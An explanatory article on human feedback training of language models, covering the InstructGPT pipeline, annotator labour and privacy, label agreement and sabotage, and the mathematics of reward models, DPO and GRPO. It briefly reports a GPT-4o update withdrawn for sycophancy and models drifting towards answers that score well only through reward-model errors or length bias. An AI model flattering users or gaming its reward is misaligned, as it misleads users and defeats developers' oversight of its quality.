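# Human feedback training and pre-release evaluation of frontier language models

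## What is human feedback training, and where does it fit before release?

In human feedback training, people compare, rate or rewrite a language model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of what they approved and less of what they rejected. The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It became famous with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and leading chatbots have relied on some version of it since. It comes late in a model's development, after the long training on web text and before the public gets access. People make similar judgements when they test the model before release and when they decide whether it is good enough to ship.

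### From base model to release

A developer starts with a base model, which is trained only to predict text. A base model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a base model might continue the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", because a list of questions is plausible text. When Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, the opening words of a sentence about the US president in 2006, it named George W. Bush and then produced calendar trivia and scraps of web page. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped. The difference comes from post-training, which is all the training after the base model that shapes how the assistant behaves.

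*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) details the steps for InstructGPT, an assistant that OpenAI built from its base model GPT-3. OpenAI had annotators (people paid to rate, compare or rewrite model answers under written instructions) write good answers to prompts. It then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, gives the model its basic tendency to respond to requests.

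To collect preferences, annotators next ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, which consist of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the one the annotator preferred. A single ranking yields many pairs, since four answers give six pairs and nine give 36.

OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. The team took a fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer that turns its internal state into text, and had it output a single number instead. For each pair, training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other answer's. A score has no meaning by itself because comparisons determine only the differences between scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

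The last training step is reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored answers more likely and poorly scored answers less likely. InstructGPT wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them without human review, and the training algorithm used the scores to adjust InstructGPT. OpenAI also applied a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting version, since a model that drifts too far can produce answers that score well only because of errors in the reward model. A team can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the improved model's answers and using them to train a new reward model.

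A candidate model is a trained version that the developer is considering for release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests candidates when it updates ChatGPT. OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which test the candidate on fixed prompts without live users, and safety evaluations, some of which can block a launch. In hands-on testing, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", experienced staff use the candidate without a script and judge how it behaves. If the candidate still looks promising, OpenAI runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns a small number of live users to the new model or the current one. Someone then weighs all the results and decides whether to release the candidate.

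### Why people judge, and why they compare

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, but researchers have used formulas as substitutes. In summarisation, they long relied on ROUGE, an automatic score for how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a human-written one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) cites several critics who found that ROUGE tracks human opinion poorly. The paper's own experiment supports this, since people preferred summaries produced by training against a reward model to those produced by training against ROUGE.

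Imitating good examples avoids the need for a formula, but it teaches the model to reproduce a particular text, piece by piece. Stiennon and colleagues note that the training objective does not distinguish important deviations, such as making up a fact, from trivial ones, such as picking a different synonym. The model also learns to copy the weak examples along with the strong ones. Preferences, by contrast, apply to the whole answer and, as Lambert stresses, include examples of what to avoid.

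People also find judging easier than writing. Most readers can tell which of two condolence letters is kinder, but far fewer could write the kinder one. Liu and colleagues give this as a main reason to move from written demonstrations to comparisons, particularly for qualities such as tone, politeness and harmlessness that have no single correct version. It is less clear whether comparisons also work better than numerical ratings. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviews 95 papers on the subject and describes two early ones that found ratings more useful than pairwise choices. Those results come from older, much weaker language systems, and comparison has been the common practice since.

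A comparison shows only which of the given answers a person preferred, though, and Lambert points out that all of them can be wrong. The preferences also belong to particular people. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted InstructGPT to the stated preferences of their annotators and researchers, not to human values more broadly.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Training machines on human judgments predates chatbots. Lambert traces it to TAMER, a 2008 system in which people scored an agent's actions as it performed them. But a learning agent may need thousands of hours of practice, more than people can watch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a model to predict human judgments and used its predictions in their place. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and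 simulated robots and picked the better clip, usually within five seconds. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which the researchers saw no obvious way to write a reward by hand. The researchers wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but can't demonstrate it, a description that fits conversation well.

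OpenAI then applied the method to text. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and measured how often annotators preferred a model's summary to the original poster's. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback won 61% of these comparisons, while a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries won 43%. InstructGPT widened the task from summaries to nearly anything OpenAI's customers typed. Annotators preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, InstructGPT's win rate, meaning the share of side-by-side comparisons in which its answer was preferred, was 85%. It fell to 71% when GPT-3 got worked examples in its prompt, so part of the gap came from prompts that hadn't made the task clear to GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also found that InstructGPT made up information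 about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where it should have stuck to a supplied text. It did no better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias, and it lost ground on some standard language tests until the team mixed some of the original text-prediction training back in.

OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT with the same methods, applied to dialogue. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and later ranked alternative replies from the chatbot. The company gave user feedback as one reason for releasing ChatGPT and put feedback tools in the interface, so members of the public also began judging its answers.

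### What developers have added since

InstructGPT's recipe is now one part of a longer process, and much of the feedback no longer comes directly from people. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, people write a set of principles and a language model judges which of two answers fits them better. These comparisons then train a reward model as usual. AI feedback is cheaper, and many teams that can't afford annotators use only that, but Lambert reports that the industry still considers human data a major advantage. The leading companies have not disclosed how they mix the two.

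A program can grade some tasks, for example by comparing a mathematics answer with the known solution. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it became popular with Tülu 3 in late 2024 and the reasoning models that followed. Most requests have no answer key, so developers have tried to approximate these checks with rubrics. A rubric splits quality into explicit criteria, a language model checks each one, and a formula combines the results into a score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this method depends strongly on the quality of the model doing the checking.

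The amounts of data have also grown. According to Lambert, the Tülu 3 recipe uses roughly a million supervised fine-tuning examples and a million preference pairs, followed by about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. In some 2026 recipes, developers train separate specialist models, then train one final model to reproduce all their skills.

*Rufus-Air (2026)*, an openly documented recipe, shows that RLHF can use little direct human input. RLHF comes late in the recipe, to make final answers concise, helpful and harmless. The developers took prompts from a public collection of human comparisons but ignored the human labels during training. An off-the-shelf reward model produced every score, and the developers subtracted a penalty for long answers. They also found that using the prompt collection unfiltered noticeably damaged other abilities, especially coding.

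Developers also use feedback from the people who use the product. A user signal is anything users do that may show what they thought of an answer, such as a thumbs-up, a reaction or a reply. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback (2025)* describes training a reward model to predict whether a user would give an answer a "Love" reaction, then using its score as a reward when training the language model.

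The process OpenAI outlined in May 2025 combines most of these pieces. The company fine-tunes a base model on a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. It then runs reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once. According to OpenAI, these cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (its public statement of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape the resulting model. The signals can conflict, as when a user dislikes a correct answer. The company has to decide how much that dislike should count, because no amount of preference data can settle it.

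### One kind of approval, three jobs

Teams use human judgement to train the model, to measure how good it has become, and to help justify releasing it. Training needs many judgements and can tolerate a fair amount of random error, but not a consistent bias, because reinforcement learning will push the model towards that bias. A measurement is most useful when it doesn't share the faults of the judgements used in training. A release decision has to account for harms that the people giving approval may not notice.

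Developers often use the same kind of approval for all three. The contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data also carried out its main evaluations, and their preference was the main metric. Ouyang and colleagues also used reward model scores to select which fine-tuned version to keep and which prompt to give the GPT-3 baseline. As a precaution, they tested InstructGPT with annotators who had produced no training data, and these annotators preferred it at about the same rate. They also told annotators in the final evaluation to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, whereas the training instructions had favoured helpfulness. The new annotators' preferences are good evidence that the model had not merely learned the quirks of one team, but much weaker evidence that it had not learned a mistake most people share.

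Favouring length is the best-documented mistake of that sort. In the 2020 summarisation project, annotators tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models drifted to the longest length allowed. The same preference then raised the models' evaluation scores. OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that annotators preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones 70% of the time, and 65% once the researchers controlled for length. Most of the improvement was real, but the researchers knew this only because they had checked length separately. Two years later, OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

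Feedback from live users can help decide which model changes go ahead. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that over ten past model updates, the predicted rate of Love reactions correlated with the actual rate at 0.95, and recommends using the predicted rate to make this decision. The correlation shows that the reward model predicts Love reactions very well, but it doesn't show whether the answers people love are good. The paper warns that the score mainly captures positive tone, and recommends also checking helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety separately.

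A test that measures only whether people approve of a model's answers can't catch cases where they approve of bad ones. In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to its GPT-4o model, trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, because users in the A/B test seemed to like it. The company withdrew the update within days for sycophancy, which means telling people what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them.

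## Who gives the feedback, and how is it collected?

Lambert notes that paid professionals produce the preference data behind the best-known language models. Developers usually hire them through outside firms. Company staff and ordinary users also judge answers.

### Contractors, experts, staff and users

Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) lists Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing among the suppliers, which recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors as well as generalists. Nieman Lab reported in February 2025 that journalists draft test prompts and grade answers for accuracy and grammar on Scale AI's Outlier platform. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (2026), the science writer Horgan quotes a Mercor recruiting email that describes generalists who write prompts and reference answers and grade a model's reasoning.

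OpenAI projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document cited by Cox (2026) in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by the technology news site 404 Media. Thousands more people rate Gemini and other Google products through the contractor GlobalLogic, according to a Guardian report reproduced by Casilli in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. One of these raters described having ten minutes for each task, which leaves little time to check an unfamiliar claim.

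Advertised pay varies widely. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a commercial listing of vacancies, showed a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates. The site's *The AI Training Rate Card* put the typical offer for US residents with expertise in law, medicine or finance at $300 from Surge AI and $24 from Volga Partners. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October.

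Hourly rates are a poor guide to income because workers can run out of tasks. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, US data workers describe low wages, unpaid training and spells of waiting for tasks. The sociologist Antonio Casilli found that data labellers are generally aged 18 to 30 and mostly live in low-wage countries, according to an AFP report he reproduces in *New Report by AFP*. TIME found that Kenyan workers who labelled disturbing text for ChatGPT's content filter took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Building ChatGPT’s AI content filters devastated workers’ mental health*. The newer, better-paid jobs exist because models have improved, and telling a good chemistry answer from a plausible one now requires knowing chemistry.

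Buying this labour is slow and expensive for developers. Lambert describes a small contract as costing around $500,000 and lasting about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Teams expect to throw away more of the early deliveries, while they and the supplier are still settling the instructions. Some suppliers have delivered what they agreed to only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

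Staff label fewer items than contractors do, but they write the instructions and often label a sample to check the contractors' work. Users give feedback for free and without instructions, by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button or choosing between two answers from the chatbot. Lambert once received two ChatGPT answers so similar in content that OpenAI would have learned very little from the choice.

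### One prompt, five forms of judgement

Suppose a user asks, "My sourdough starter smells like nail polish remover. Should I throw it out?" Answer A explains that the starter is underfed and recommends feeding it more often. Answer B congratulates the user on taking up baking and gives the same explanation, but doesn't recommend feeding the starter more often. It also says the starter should be thrown out if it has pink or orange streaks. An annotator could judge these answers in five ways.

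| Form | What the annotator might record | What it captures | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | A is better than B | Which answer this person prefers | The reason, and whether either answer is good |
| Rating | A: 4 out of 5. B: 3 out of 5 | A rough level of quality for each answer | The reason; one person's 4 is another's 3 |
| Checklist | Correct cause: both. Feeding advice: A. Mould warning: B. No flattery: A | Which requirements each answer meets | Anything missing from the list, and relative importance unless the items carry weights |
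| Critique | "B never says to feed it. A should mention mould." | Reasons and possible repairs | A number or an order that training can use directly |
| Rewrite | "No, it's hungry. Feed it more often, and discard it only if you see pink or orange streaks." | A complete example of a better answer | Which of the changes mattered most |

Developers can learn more than a plain choice reveals by asking raters how strongly they prefer one answer. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which forces raters to choose a side. Teams often discard this detail, however, and train the reward model only on which answer the rater preferred.

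Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues point out in *Bridging the Gap*, a 2023 survey of feedback methods, that reducing a complex answer to one number is hard and poorly defined, even though ratings seem to carry more information than choices. Ratings also produce ties between answers of similar quality. A team can turn ratings into preference pairs by matching the highest-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. If the annotator had given both sourdough answers a 4, this method would have produced no pair.

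People who write checklists make much of the judgement before anyone scores an answer. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that contractors sometimes write the scoring guides that developers use both to train models and to evaluate them. Reusing a guide saves expert labour, but if the expert forgets to list an item, such as a warning about mould, it will be missing from the scoring of every answer judged with that guide.

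Critiques and rewrites take longer. A rewrite can go straight into supervised fine-tuning, but a critique needs an extra step before a model can learn from it. In one method that Fernandes and colleagues describe, a language model reads the critique and writes several revised answers. The researchers then keep the revisions that best fit the feedback and train the model to imitate them. Translation uses a more structured form of critique, in which professional translators mark each faulty stretch of text and record the type and severity of the error.

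None of the five removes the annotator's own biases. Lambert lists a tendency to prefer a response based on its opening words. In the sourdough case, this could sway the annotator for or against B before they reach its useful warning.

### Project Lily

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of this work at a leading developer. It draws on leaked instruction guides, Slack channels, real prompts and an interview with a person who works with the prompts. Hundreds of OpenAI contractors on the project read what ChatGPT users have typed, sometimes whole conversations.

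A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt and summarises what the user seems to want. The contractor then rates and critiques a set of answers from ChatGPT. ctsd's *ChatGPT-Daten* (2026), a German consultancy's summary of the reporting, mentions a seven-point rating scale. According to one of the instruction guides, an excellent answer understands the user's intent, helps accurately and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

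Contractors have a good deal of discretion over what "appropriately" means, though other guidance narrows it. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which relays details from Cox's article, reports that contractors check for sycophancy, condescension, emojis and "AI-speak". ChatGPT may say that it found information but may not claim human experience, such as by starting a sentence with "as a chef". One contractor complained that the rules keep changing and often contradict each other. The job pays more than $50 an hour.

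Having contractors rate answers to other people's prompts can make flattery easier to detect. Lambert asks whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, a question he credits to the researcher John Schulman. A user who has just shared a business plan may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant, while a contractor reading the same reply has less reason to. But the contractor has to guess what the user wanted, and one who misreads the request will rate the answers against the wrong aim. Asking for a written summary of the request at least lets anyone who checks the work spot the mistake.

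Project Lily's ratings are weaker evidence about accuracy. Under the guide, answers should give accurate help, but Tech Times UK reports that the contractors flag only obvious mistakes. A high rating therefore shows that an answer read well to a contractor who probably did not look anything up.

The contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include past uses of the chatbot and roughly where the person lives. Some of the users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote private. OpenAI told Cox that it first runs conversations through a version of Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information. In its description of the model, OpenAI acknowledges that Privacy Filter can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous private references, and can remove too much or too little when it has little context.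 The guides tell contractors to escalate any personal information they come across.

Other developers also have people review chats. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it uses human review to improve its models. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), the company reviews chats only from users who turn on the relevant setting, and it removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users that humans review some saved chats. Contractors for Meta told Business Insider that they could see users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses, according to *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025). OpenAI may use consumer chats unless the user opts out, so it can draw on a broader range of conversations than a company that requires users to opt in.

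### How often do annotators agree?

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Two people who each mark 95% of answers "safe" at random, without reading them, would agree on 90.5% of the answers (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05).

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the possible improvement over chance the annotators achieved:

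κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two careless annotators score zero because their observed agreement equals the chance level. Perfect agreement scores one. Researchers often use a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, when there are more than two annotators, some labels are missing, or the labels form a scale on which a 4 is closer to a 5 than to a 1.

InstructGPT is still a useful reference because OpenAI published far more about its annotators than developers usually do now. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. The screening measured how often candidates agreed with the researchers about which text was sensitive and which answers were better, and how well they answered sensitive prompts. Candidates also said which social groups' sensitivities they felt able to recognise. The selected contractors agreed with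 one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A separate group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the screening test, agreed on 77.3%, so the screening does not explain the level of agreement. In OpenAI's earlier summarisation project, its researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

With two options and a chance level of one half, 72.6% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.45. This could mean that every pair has a better answer and each annotator independently picks it 84% of the time, or that everybody agrees on 45% of the pairs and opinion is evenly split on the rest. More labels per pair would reveal the better answer in the first case, but would only measure the division more precisely in the second. Neither situation guarantees that the majority is right, since a persuasive but false answer can mislead all of the annotators at once.

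### Why do they disagree?

Telling these situations apart requires collecting several labels for each pair and examining where they disagree. Michael Zhang and colleagues did this in *Diverging Preferences* (2024), using two datasets in which several people had judged the same answers. They sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories under four headings: unclear requests, style, refusals and annotator error. Most disagreements came from causes such as unclear requests and differences in stylistic taste rather than from simple mistakes.

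Annotators may disagree because a request is unclear. If someone asks for "a short summary of the French Revolution", one annotator may reward three sentences and another three paragraphs, though both are following the instructions. Clearer instructions might settle this case by defining "short", but the ratings would then reflect the developer's definition and not the annotators' preferences. Disagreements about refusals are harder to settle that way, because two people who read the same borderline request correctly may still differ on whether a chatbot should answer it.

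Carelessness also causes annotators to disagree, and from the labels alone it can look just like a difference in values. Having the same person judge the same answers again helps to tell the two apart. Someone with an unusual but settled view will usually make the same choice a week later, even if the order of the answers changes, while someone clicking at random will match their earlier choice only about half the time.

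Zhang and colleagues also found that standard reward models tend to give one answer a clearly higher score even when the annotators were divided. A developer who keeps only the majority label loses the record of disagreement needed to notice this.

### Cheating and sabotage

Written rules and screening cannot guarantee that a person made the judgement. Cox's second article draws on interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two of them said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said that in a group of thousands there were "tons that have been caught". Another admitted to using AI for "a little boost" and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the authenticity of the work. Mercor, which had employed two of the three, said that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms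 has done so.

Other contractors review the work for signs of AI use. Their instructions describe AI detection tools as unreliable and forbid them, along with Grammarly and AI translation. The reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast completion, and must "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". They must not tell the suspected person which signs they noticed, since that would make future cheating harder to spot.

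Judging the overall pattern makes sense because many people use dashes and some work quickly. But reviewers rarely learn who used AI, so nobody knows how many honest workers these methods wrongly flag or how many cheats they miss. The methods also work best on written critiques. If a contractor just clicks on the answer a chatbot recommends, there is no prose to examine, and the label OpenAI bought as a human preference actually records another model's choice.

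A fourth contractor, who has worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of others were also rating.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 preference pairs, and careful annotators choose the better answer 80% of the time. Now suppose 100 of the labels come from someone who either clicks at random or always picks the answer they think is worse.

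| Source of the labels | Better answer wins | Worse answer wins | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 careful | 800 | 200 | 600 |
| 900 careful, 100 random | 770 | 230 | 540 |
| 900 careful, 100 reversed | 740 | 260 | 480 |

Random clicking adds 50 votes to each side, which shrinks the margin by 10%. Reversal shrinks it by 20%, because each reversed label takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. In general, a random share *r* multiplies the margin by 1 − *r*, and a reversed share *s* multiplies it by 1 − 2*s*. To be as confident as before about which answers are better, the developer would need roughly 37% more labels with random clicking and 88% more with reversal, assuming the same mix of annotators. If more than half the labels are reversed, collecting more data strengthens the evidence for the worse answer, whereas random labels never favour the worse answer on average.

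One saboteur among hundreds does little harm unless the bad labels are concentrated in one part of the dataset. Project Lily's contractors choose their own tasks, so a person who always took medical questions could reverse a large share of the medical labels while barely changing the overall total. Developers can look for this by mixing in pairs with known answers and comparing each person's score with the average. Giving every pair to several people also limits the damage but multiplies the cost. Meta has examined this trade-off by testing single against triple review.

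### Whose preferences do the labels represent?

A dataset can pass all these checks and still represent a narrow group. Of the 19 InstructGPT annotators who answered a demographic survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi.

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues built *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) to show what changes when different people do the rating. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples that reflected the UK and US populations. Each person completed a survey about their background and what they wanted from a chatbot, then held up to six conversations, some on any subject they liked and others about values or controversial issues. Up to four unnamed models answered each opening message, the participant scored the answers on a sliding scale from 1 to 100, and the conversation continued with the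 preferred model. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models and links every score to a profile of the person who gave it.

In PRISM, different groups of participants ranked the models differently, so a developer's choice of the "best" model would depend on whom it asked. Some of this variation may come from the topics people chose, since a model can be good at travel advice and poor at discussing abortion. PRISM recruited participants online and required fluent English, which excludes most of the world's population.

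Meta's Community Alignment project addressed a different limitation, which is that raters can only express preferences that the available answers allow. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Lily Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 leading models. The people's preferences varied much more than the models' answers. If all the answers to a question about caring for elderly parents put personal independence first, an annotator who puts family duty first can't express that preference, and the dataset will record a preference about wording instead.

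The team solved this by prompting a model to generate the answers as a set, with each answer expressing different values. Methods for learning varied preferences worked significantly better on answers produced this way. The researchers then used the technique to collect almost 200,000 comparisons from more than 3,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 prompts, so it is possible to compare how different people respond to the same choice.

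Even with a broader sample of raters, the developer must decide how to combine their feedback. If 60% of people want blunt feedback on their writing and 40% want gentle feedback, a model trained to please the average rater may be blunt with everyone. The developer could instead let users choose a style, or train the model to ask which they prefer. The developer may want one rule for all users on other questions, such as whether the model should help with a risky but legal activity, and then it has to decide whose objections count.

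## How do collected preferences change a model?

A preference pair records only that someone liked one answer more than another. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model writes, including answers nobody has read. Developers usually convert preferences into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things from paired comparisons.

### From choices to scores

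The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer has a hidden strength *p*, which is always positive, and that a judge picks A over B with probability

P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

An answer three times as strong as its rival wins three comparisons in four. A neural network can output negative numbers, so researchers write each strength as *e* raised to a score *r*. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) then gives

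P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The predicted probability that a rater prefers one response to another is the logistic function of the first response's score minus the second's. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

To train the reward model, developers penalise it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's actual choice:

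loss = −ln P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)

Suppose the model scores A one point above B, which gives A a 0.73 probability of being chosen. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. Each label also changes the gap between the scores in proportion to the probability the model had given to the opposite choice, so a label for A widens the gap in proportion to 0.27 and a label for B narrows it in proportion to 0.73. If 73 of 100 annotators choose A, these changes cancel and the gap settles at 1.

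In principle, the gap between a reward model's scores for two responses reflects how divided people are over them. If a developer keeps only the majority label, no dissenting labels remain to limit the gap, and training keeps widening it. This may partly explain why Michael Zhang and colleagues found that reward models clearly favored one response in pairs that had split the annotators. Most pairs have only one label anyway, so the model has to estimate the split from similar pairs. Lambert notes that developers usually go through the data only once, because repeated training on the same pairs tends to make a reward model overfit them.

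The formula also assumes that one number can stand for everything people like about an answer. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, says real preferences break this assumption because they drift during labelling, depend on how someone frames the question and have several dimensions. They can also be circular. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce their choices. Lambert still considers the formula a useful approximation that often works well.

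### From scores to a changed model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual goal of the reinforcement learning step. The developer wants to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over the answers the new model gives, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new probability and its starting probability. An unchanged model has a KL of zero. The number β sets how strongly movement is penalised. In practice, the training program subtracts β times the log ratio from each answer's score, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes the answers that still score well more likely.

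The goal has an exact ideal solution:

new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward/β)

If a model gives answers A and B equally often and A's reward is one point higher, setting β to 1 changes the odds to e to 1 in favor of A, or 73%. With β at 0.25, they become e⁴ to 1, or 98%. If the model originally gave A only 1% of the time, the same two settings would raise that to about 3% and 36%. An answer with a starting probability of zero would stay at zero, so this step changes how often a model gives answers that were already possible.

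With a low β, the model may rarely give the responses that the minorities discussed above prefer. A reward gap of 1 means that 27% of people prefer B. At a β of 1, the model gives B 27% of the time, but at 0.25 it almost never does. If 60% of people prefer blunt feedback and 40% prefer gentle feedback, the reward gap is only 0.41, but with β at 0.1 the model would be blunt 98% of the time.

Nobody can compute the ideal solution directly for a language model, because making the probabilities add up to one requires a sum over every possible answer. Reinforcement learning approaches that solution by sampling answers and adjusting the model a little at a time. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the KL penalty guards against errors in the reward model and also stops the language model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

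### Best-of-n, DPO and GRPO

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which improves answers without changing the language model. The developer generates *n* answers to a prompt, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. This suits a team that wants to try out a reward model before committing to a training run, or that has computation to spare for each reply. Generating sixteen answers takes sixteen times as much computation as generating one. A team can also fine-tune the model on the winning answers so that it learns to produce such answers in one attempt.

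Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the ideal solution to express the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

reward = β × ln(new probability / starting probability) + a constant for the prompt

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels, and with it the sum that was impossible to compute. The developer can put this expression into the loss above and train the language model directly on preference pairs. If training has doubled the chosen answer's probability and halved the rejected one's, their log ratios differ by ln 4, or 1.39. With β at 1, the model then assigns the label a probability of 80%. With β at 0.1, the probability is only 53%, so training continues to push the two answers apart. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly get the most weight,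 and a simpler version without this weighting made the model produce degenerate text.

In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. It suits teams with a fixed set of comparisons and limited computing power. However, the comparisons may come from a different model, or an older version of the same one, and provide little information about the current model's mistakes. Lambert reports that preference data works best when the answers come from the model in training or a close relative. Online DPO addresses this problem by repeatedly sampling new pairs from the current model and having a judge label them. Other methods, such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, can use ratings of single answers, like a thumbs-up.

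Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, keeps the reinforcement learning but simplifies the bookkeeping. PPO normally trains an extra network to estimate what score to expect on each prompt. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses the group's average instead:

advantage = (answer's reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3. Their advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67, so training makes the last answer more likely and the others less likely. If every answer in a group gets the same score, the advantages are all zero and the scores don't change the model.

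Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also cancel a reward that a developer believes is working. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used GRPO to train AI judges of short stories. A correct verdict earned one point, plus a second if the judge was also reliably right when the stories came in the opposite order. But within each group, either every correct verdict earned the bonus or none did. Doubling all the rewards in a group also doubles their standard deviation, so the advantages stayed practically the same and the consistency bonus had no effect.

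GRPO has become a common choice where a program or another model can easily score many answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used it to train the specialist models behind its 2026 flagship, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). NVIDIA used it with human-preference data to train a small open model described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025).

### AI judges

Both of those developers have also replaced the reward model that outputs a single number with a generative reward model, a language model that writes an assessment before giving its verdict. NVIDIA's version reads the conversation and two candidate answers, reasons through their strengths and weaknesses, scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. NVIDIA still used human judgements, training the model partly on public collections of human comparisons. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites several studies in which generative reward models handled unfamiliar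 answers better than Bradley-Terry models did.

A generative reward model that reasons takes more compute to run than one that outputs a single number, and it isn't always better. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that single-number models were stronger at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gained little from scaling to 70 billion, while generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

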